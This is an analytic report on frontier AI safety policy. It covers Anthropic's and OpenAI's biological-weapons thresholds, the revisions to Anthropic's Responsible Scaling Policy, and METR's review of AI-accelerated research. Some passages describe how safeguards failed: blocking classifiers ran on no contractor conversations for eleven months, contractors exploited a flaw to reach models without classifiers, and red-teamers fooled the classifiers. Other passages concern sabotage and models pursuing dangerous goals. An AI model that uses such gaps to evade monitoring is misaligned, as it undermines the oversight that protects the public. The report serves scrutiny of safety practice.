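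Seven invited experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could save days of research, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. These findings are hard to apply to a threshold about novices, because the people likely to gain most already had some expertise.

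The blogpost *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning is a good defence against gradual drift, but it also means that OpenAI could probably have made the same decision one model earlier.

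### The burden of proof

Under an ordinary if-then commitment, a company must have safeguards in place only once someone has shown that its model crossed the threshold, so unclear evidence favours the company. Anthropic had reversed this in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. This requirement partly replaced a fixed sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped in the same revision because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

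The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to determine when the threshold was crossed. It may be impossible to say which Claude model was first able to help a novice significantly, but the answer matters much less if the protections were already in place.

A company still has to build the protections in time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on ASL-3 protections while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic had a commercial reason to start early, since its policy would have stopped it from releasing a model that needed the protections until they were in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not exclude the risk.

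The weakness is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. Nobody can rule out anything completely, so a company has to decide how small a chance it will accept. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure. Both of Anthropic's new models were below its 2.8 line, but it was comfortable with an uplift of 1.70 and uncomfortable with 2.53. Outsiders cannot tell where between those two numbers it became uncomfortable, or whether that point would be the same for a model it needed to release quickly.

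Acting early also weakens the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, because a company that has already paid for the protections gains little from an expensive trial. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. By 2026 the provisional measure had become the normal one, and Anthropic's policy committed it to maintaining or improving the protections. When it released Claude Opus 5 that July, the company still wrote only that it would "treat" the model as able to help with known weapons.

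### Too cautious, or too vague about what comes next

Some people think that the companies overreacted and that models only repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. Boaz Barak of OpenAI addressed this objection when ChatGPT agent launched, in remarks quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. The control group in Anthropic's trial had the internet and still scored far lower, which partly answers the objection. But making a weapon takes much more than writing a better plan, and the critical errors in the trial leave the sceptics with a reasonable case.

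The stronger complaint is that the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic kept the Opus 4 safeguards narrow to limit this burden. It aimed its classifiers at long chains of help towards the most destructive weapons, and accepted that people could still extract isolated facts. It still expected the classifiers to flag some harmless requests.

By 2026, the precautions had become a greater burden on legitimate research. Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model, passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concedes that Fable therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company defends the restriction on the grounds that the model can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and it promises access for trusted researchers. Anthropic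 also reports actual biological misuse, which its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists as one of seven kinds of harmful activity the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defends OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. But it also asks how OpenAI would vet researchers who need access and how quickly the company could detect and stop malicious users.

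Critics on the other side worried that Anthropic had met one threshold while leaving the next one vague. The company had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, but dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before the Opus 4 launch. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared on launch day. Anthropic answered that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

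Anthropic described the next level, ASL-4, as covering models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and said that Opus 4 was far below it. Some of the evidence for this was thin. One test used questions about unusual biological engineering and had neither a pass mark nor a completed human baseline. Anthropic counted a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence that the new model was safe. Opus 4 scored 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7.

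A company that only compares each new model with the previous one can cross a threshold in small steps without noticing. Anthropic recognised this "frog-boiling effect" and declined to treat such a comparison as strong grounds for ruling out a crossing. OpenAI cited the same danger as its reason for acting on ChatGPT agent.

### The thresholds in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, it stopped using AI Safety Levels to plan for future models. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and instead described the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. Anthropic now uses the label only for protections already in use, which is why Opus 5 still has "ASL-3 protections".

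Anthropic's policy now separates known chemical and biological weapons from new ones. The threshold for known weapons keeps the old wording about people with basic technical backgrounds. The threshold for new weapons, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Before the revision, a model reached that threshold if it could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Now it has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, meaning that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to complete work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that halved the team's time but could not replace the specialist might cross the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

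Soon afterwards, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the revised threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic would have struggled to rule out a crossing under the old wording and the reasoning it had used for Opus 4.

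Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing a specialist is a sensible main scenario, but worries about attackers who use a model in other ways. He also expects any leading company to change a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, but would prefer companies to honour it, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. He is right that the timing looks bad, since a revision is much easier to trust when it is made well before models come close to the threshold.

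Numerical estimates have not removed the need for judgement. According to Zvi, the August report gives each potential attacker a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting such a weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. For ten attackers, those figures give a chance of use between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the report's range. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low.

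### Eleven months without the classifiers

The same Risk Report disclosed a failure in the protections. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the answers. Its blocking classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

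The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic had left the vetting of these workers to the vendors, and wrote that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

Anthropic later had a Claude model search every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people tested the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still corrected its February 2026 risk report, raising its rating of the biological and chemical risk from "very low"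 to "low".

The near miss shows that a company has to monitor its safeguards as closely as its models' capabilities. Anthropic had tested what Opus 4 could do and paid outsiders to look for ways to fool the classifiers, but neither kind of test reveals that a classifier is switched off. The logging was off too, so Anthropic could not tell from the lack of alerts whether anyone had misused the model.

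A simple check could have caught the problem within days. Anthropic could regularly test every route by which people reach its models with a harmless request that the classifiers are supposed to block, and investigate whenever a model answers it. It could also publish the share of its traffic that the classifiers cover, next to the capability results in each risk report.

A second incident on the same platforms strengthens the case. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not flagged it.

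Anthropic said that finding the classifier gap made it think it was more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. Zvi agrees with this worry, and says that if someone told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers were not running. He also credits Anthropic for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from any rival, so outsiders cannot tell whether other companies have avoided such gaps or have not yet looked for them.

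## Anthropic's scaling policy: from a promise to pause to a dated roadmap

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023. Most revisions adjusted details, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop training or releasing models if their safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals with target dates instead.

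### Nine versions in three years

The version in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a changelog going back to the start.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Matched safeguards to levels of capability, with a pause if the safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Required a case that each model was well short of the thresholds; added a threshold for AI research |
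| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added the roadmap, risk reports and recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
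| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, a say over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; changed which staff see unredacted risk reports |

The promise to pause barely changed until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

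Anthropic's policy always included an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it grew. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

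The pause therefore depended on competitors' behaviour long before version 3.0. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people outside the company understood the promise as unconditional. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West summarised the promise as being that if Anthropic thought its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

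Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. Version 1.0 of the policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. Version 2.0 turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, because Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not justify ASL-3.

Version 2.2 relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. That is plausible, but the timing makes it look as though Anthropic fitted the standard to what it had already built.

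Anthropic also added new thresholds during this period, so not every change loosened the policy. It announced version 3.0 far more openly than version 2.1. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that the company's version history page had not highlighted the dropped promise about ASL-4, which appeared only in a linked document showing the edits.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

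When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said the old policy had partly worked. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to build better classifiers, other developers had followed its example, and governments had begun to require companies to publish such frameworks.

Thresholds, however, had proved much harder to judge than Anthropic expected. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests cannot establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could add its own safeguards on evidence like this,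 as it did for Opus 4, but it could hardly expect its rivals to do the same.

Anthropic also concluded that one company could not build some of the later safeguards alone. RAND's highest security level, level 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND calls this "currently not possible" and expects it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

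The last reason is competition. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do leading safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped governments would solve this problem, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

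The argument about security is the strongest of the three. If a company promises to stop unless it does something impossible, it has promised to stop, and it is better to discuss the promise in those terms.

The argument about ambiguity is weaker, because doubt about whether a model is dangerous is also a reason for caution. Anthropic's policy already covered doubtful cases by requiring the company to make an affirmative case for safety. Following that rule was practical at ASL-3 but might not have been at ASL-4.

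The argument about competition depends on how close rivals are, how weak their protections are and how much good Anthropic does by staying ahead. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

### Two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

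| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of these kinds | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
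| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete security, monitoring, alignment and testing projects, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

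Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and sabotage. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but doesn't guarantee safety. The gap between the safeguards it recommends and those it plans is therefore widest for automated research, where the potential danger is greatest. The recommendations there would probably require controls strong enough to stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on using the models, while Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of projects.

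Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It did give up its commitment to stronger protections later, notably security against theft by states, which is now only a recommendation.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix on competitors preserves part of the old promise. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and covers three situations:

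- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

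The list leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that situation, which Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, the company has no duty to wait.

Companies know little about the models their rivals have in training, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The appendix leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is unsure about competitors, whereas under the 2024 policy, uncertainty about a model's abilities was a reason to add safeguards.

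Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause in other circumstances too, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Because pausing is optional, outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to it.

### Risk reports and outside review

Much of version 3.0 replaces requirements for particular safeguards with requirements to explain. In each risk report, Anthropic must analyse every main threat, discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports also cover models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Williams and Freund consider this coverage a meaningful advance, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

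Stricter rules apply if Anthropic concludes that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but continues partly because its own models add little to that risk. The company must then compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules retain part of METR's 2023 proposal, under which a company that continued because of its rivals would have to admit that its work was no longer safe.

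External review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge the report's conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see almost all of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company explains the narrow conditions by saying that no well-established organisations do this work and that it is already running pilots. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help such organisations get started by committing to work with them.

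Later revisions strengthened these checks in some ways and loosened them in others. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review even when neither condition applies, so management no longer controls every way a review can start. In July, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. But the policy relies partly on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version omits too much, and there may now be fewer of them.

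### The roadmap's goals and results

Anthropic describes its Frontier Safety Roadmap as a set of public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. The results below, up to 19 October 2026, come from the current roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished, changed or dropped.

| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's own grading |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse its rules on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
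| Start one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
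| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with less adversarial testing than intended |
| Find ways around its classifiers better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development and search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
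| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open |

The classifier goal is the clearest success. Anthropic had said in advance that its internal method must do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around the protections. It tried an automated system on eight questions with three generations of biological-weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty took weeks or months. The test measures how easily someone can fool a classifier that is running, so it would not have revealed that the classifiers were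 off for contractors' conversations.

Anthropic postponed the secure research environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on the longer list of security improvements. By October it had gone beyond the promised inventory and built a prototype, but had done little on physical security, which was part of the original project. "Broadly achieved" is a fair description, though a stricter grader might not have chosen it.

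The constitution goal is harder to judge. Claude's constitution sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and the company had promised to keep the public version current. It originally had 90 days to update the public version after changing the document internally. In July it revised the rule so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the change. This revision, which Anthropic called a clarification, gives the company more time.

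In October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That could mean the data was clean or the checks were weak. Anthropic says it is thinking about which alignment goals would be most effective. For now, the roadmap has no dated goal for preventing models from causing harm on their own, although alignment is one of its four areas.

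### What Anthropic gained and lost by using dates

The dates make it much easier to see whether Anthropic is making progress. The company had never fully defined ASL-4, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was on course to meet that standard. Within eight months, Anthropic had completed several of the roadmap's goals, postponed one and retired another, and had published explanations for all of them. Staff also know what to build and by when. And Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, since admitting it no longer triggers a pause.

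The policy no longer makes progress on models depend on safeguards. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. The dates therefore rest on a forecast. But the broad list of security improvements is not due until July 2027, so if the forecast is right, Anthropic could have such systems for months before it finishes the work. The old policy would, at least in principle, have delayed the models until the safeguards were ready, while the roadmap lets Anthropic continue with both on separate schedules.

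Anthropic also chose goals that were "ambitious, yet achievable". Achievable goals are sensible for motivating staff, who may give up on a standard they think is impossible. But a company may be able to achieve much less by next January than the danger requires, so it could meet every goal and still be unprepared.

Anthropic could combine the two approaches by giving its most important goals both a date and a threshold. For example, it could promise to finish the security improvements by 1 July 2027 or before it uses a model that can automate its research, whichever comes first. That would bring back the possibility of a pause, which Anthropic wants to avoid, so it could start with a smaller consequence, such as limiting how many employees and AI agents can use the model until the work is done.

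### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics argue that a company was never really committed to a promise if it drops the promise when it starts to restrict what the company can do. The timing supports their case well. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its first AI research threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

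In fairness, Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6, and it changed the policy before the policy had required a pause for any model. Anthropic withdrew the promise without having broken it, but did so as the promise was becoming harder to keep.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about model releases. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument, then decides for itself what counts as one. The commitments that seem to matter most, he writes, are the risk reports, the roadmap and the approvals senior people must give for big advances in capability.

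Chris Painter is the director of METR, which helped create the idea behind the policy. He liked the revised policy's public reports and goals but worried that without a clear threshold the company could accept a little more risk each time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. He took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

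Many other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new reports and goals.

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had also drawn on these frameworks. Their rules still apply, because they require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But Anthropic now uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. In a list of complaints that Zvi reproduces, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this document is weaker and contains nothing binding on models used inside the company.

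Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin that both the rewrite and the separate framework were necessary for flexibility, and listed costly things that Anthropic had done for safety anyway. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy's thresholds did not require that delay. This is good evidence that the company can show restraint without a rule, but it is less reassuring about what Anthropic will do next time, or under different leaders.

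Anthropic also lost trust over the rewrite. Some people complained that the company had made its promise look more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct that impression. They understand why people might now doubt the new commitments too, and think regaining trust will depend on whether Anthropic keeps them.

They first reacted negatively to the change but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind; keep the promise on paper but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added; or drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so in their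 view the public lost less than it seemed to.

They also argue that a company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder. Amodei argued in June that governments should be able to block model releases, and later called for the whole industry to slow down. But Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

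Honesty is a persuasive reason to withdraw a promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep. But it does not excuse letting people believe for more than two years that the promise was firmer than it was, or explain why Anthropic replaced it with so few firm commitments. Williams and Freund suggest two that would be fairly undemanding: minimum staffing or funding for the roadmap's goals, and board approval before the release of any model above a set level of capability. Anthropic could adopt both without pausing development while its rivals carried on.

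## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Three months earlier, it had said publicly that it was still below it. Luisa Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company based the new judgement on what it expected of its next models and on its overall rate of progress.

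"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. The threshold is meant to give warning of it. A late warning would be especially harmful here because faster research leaves less time to prepare.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic's policy, in the version in force since July 2026, sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

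- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
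- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The second route requires only that Anthropic expect the doubling and that AI's part in it be plausible, which is less proof than the word "dramatic" suggests. This gives the threshold some safety buffer, since an honest forecast would trigger it before the doubling happens.

In principle, the threshold covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research because it thinks its models are probably strongest there, finds that field easier to assess, and expects that faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers.

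Anthropic has reworded this threshold more than any other. The version it added in October 2024 covered systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split that into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic dropped the lower level in its February 2026 rewrite. In April, and again on 8 July, it changed how it would judge the remaining one.

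Under the July change, a speedup from AI does not count if it only offsets a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved Anthropic's pace of progress but AI tools restored it, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might well continue instead of accelerating.

That is reasonable, but half the progress of a company in that position would come from AI, and its progress could jump suddenly as soon as the chips arrived. The change came five weeks before Anthropic published its judgement that it was below the threshold. The change probably didn't decide the result, since the company's overall progress was clearly speeding up. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

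### Double the progress takes more than double the productivity

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for an effective scale-up of 9 times. Because progress compounds, two such years bring a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81 times. A company that doubled its rate of progress would therefore scale up 81 times in one year, rather than 18.

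If computing power kept growing threefold a year, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Algorithmic progress normally supplies a factor of three a year, so this would be three years of progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

To triple the rate of algorithmic progress, researchers would have to become far more than three times as productive, because they also need computing power for their experiments, and AI tools do not supply more of that. If, for illustration, the rate rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, they would have to become nine times as productive.

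| Researchers' productivity | Gain from algorithms in a year | Effective scale-up in a year | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| 2 times normal | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| 4 times normal | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 9 times normal | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Under this assumption, researchers who work twice as fast raise the overall rate of progress by only a fifth, and they must be nine times as productive to double it. The true relationship may be quite different. If experiments need less computing power than assumed here, smaller gains in productivity would be enough to double the rate.

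Companies tend to publish figures about productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. It added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code were as good as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Kwa stressed that this was his own view and that some colleagues disagreed.

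In the table above, doubling output leaves the company well short of the threshold. Even a true eightfold gain would give a rate of only 1.9.

### Tests, surveys and the slope of an index

Task tests, which give a model a piece of research work and score the result, were once the clearest evidence of how well models do AI research. But once models score close to the maximum, the tests are saturated and no longer show further gains. In November 2025, a post by wunan on the forum LessWrong repeated the complaint that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were already close to saturation. By August 2026, the company's clearest tests had saturated, according to The Next Web.

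Once models saturated its tests, Anthropic lost its best way to show that a model was below the threshold. High scores don't provide comparable evidence that a model has reached the threshold, because a research team's job is much harder than the tests.

Staff surveys are quick and can in principle detect a change before it affects any new model, but their results are hard to believe. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

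The third measure is the slope of a combined benchmark score over time. The research group Epoch AI designed an index that merges the results of many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. If each model's score is plotted against the date it became available, a steepening line means progress has sped up. An index like this can stay useful longer than any single test because its makers can add harder tests.

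But the slope is a lagging indicator, because researchers first have to find the improvements, then train a model that uses them, then test it. Even then, one high score could be luck, so the company has to wait for more models to be confident that the slope has changed.

A hypothetical example shows how long the delay could be. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year, each model's score could be off by 3 points, and research takes four months to end up in a finished model. If research suddenly doubles in pace, the index stays on its old trend for four months. The gap between the scores and the old trend then grows by less than a point a month, so it takes another three and a half months to exceed the margin of error. By then, the company has been doing research at double speed for more than seven months and has made about fifteen months' worth of progress at the old pace.

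Better leading indicators would measure the research itself. Two candidates are the share of research work that Claude does from start to finish and spending on AI agents. By Anthropic's figures, as Rodriguez describes them, Claude's share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August, with people still supervising. That is a large change in a few months, though still far from replacing every researcher, as the first route to the threshold requires. Neither measure converts directly into a rate of progress, so the company still has to estimate how much a given change will speed up the development of its later models.

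### Anthropic's judgements in February and August

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the chance of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report and found in May that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

METR's main objections concerned a staff survey. The sample was small, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. It recommended larger and more precise surveys, along with other evidence that would change sooner.

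METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time it wrote, it had run its own tests on Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. That was a fair reason to accept the conclusion in May, but evidence of this kind could not have helped Anthropic in February, when it had to decide before anyone could see whether anything would go wrong.

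Anthropic published its next assessment, *Risk Report: August 2026*, on 14 August. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that it had not met the threshold. Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE noted, partly because its best tests had saturated.

### What METR found

Two days before that report came out, METR began a much longer study inside Anthropic. It lasted eleven weeks, until 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models; records of algorithmic improvements, computing power and headcount; internal surveys; and a forecast of a future model's performance. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

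In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

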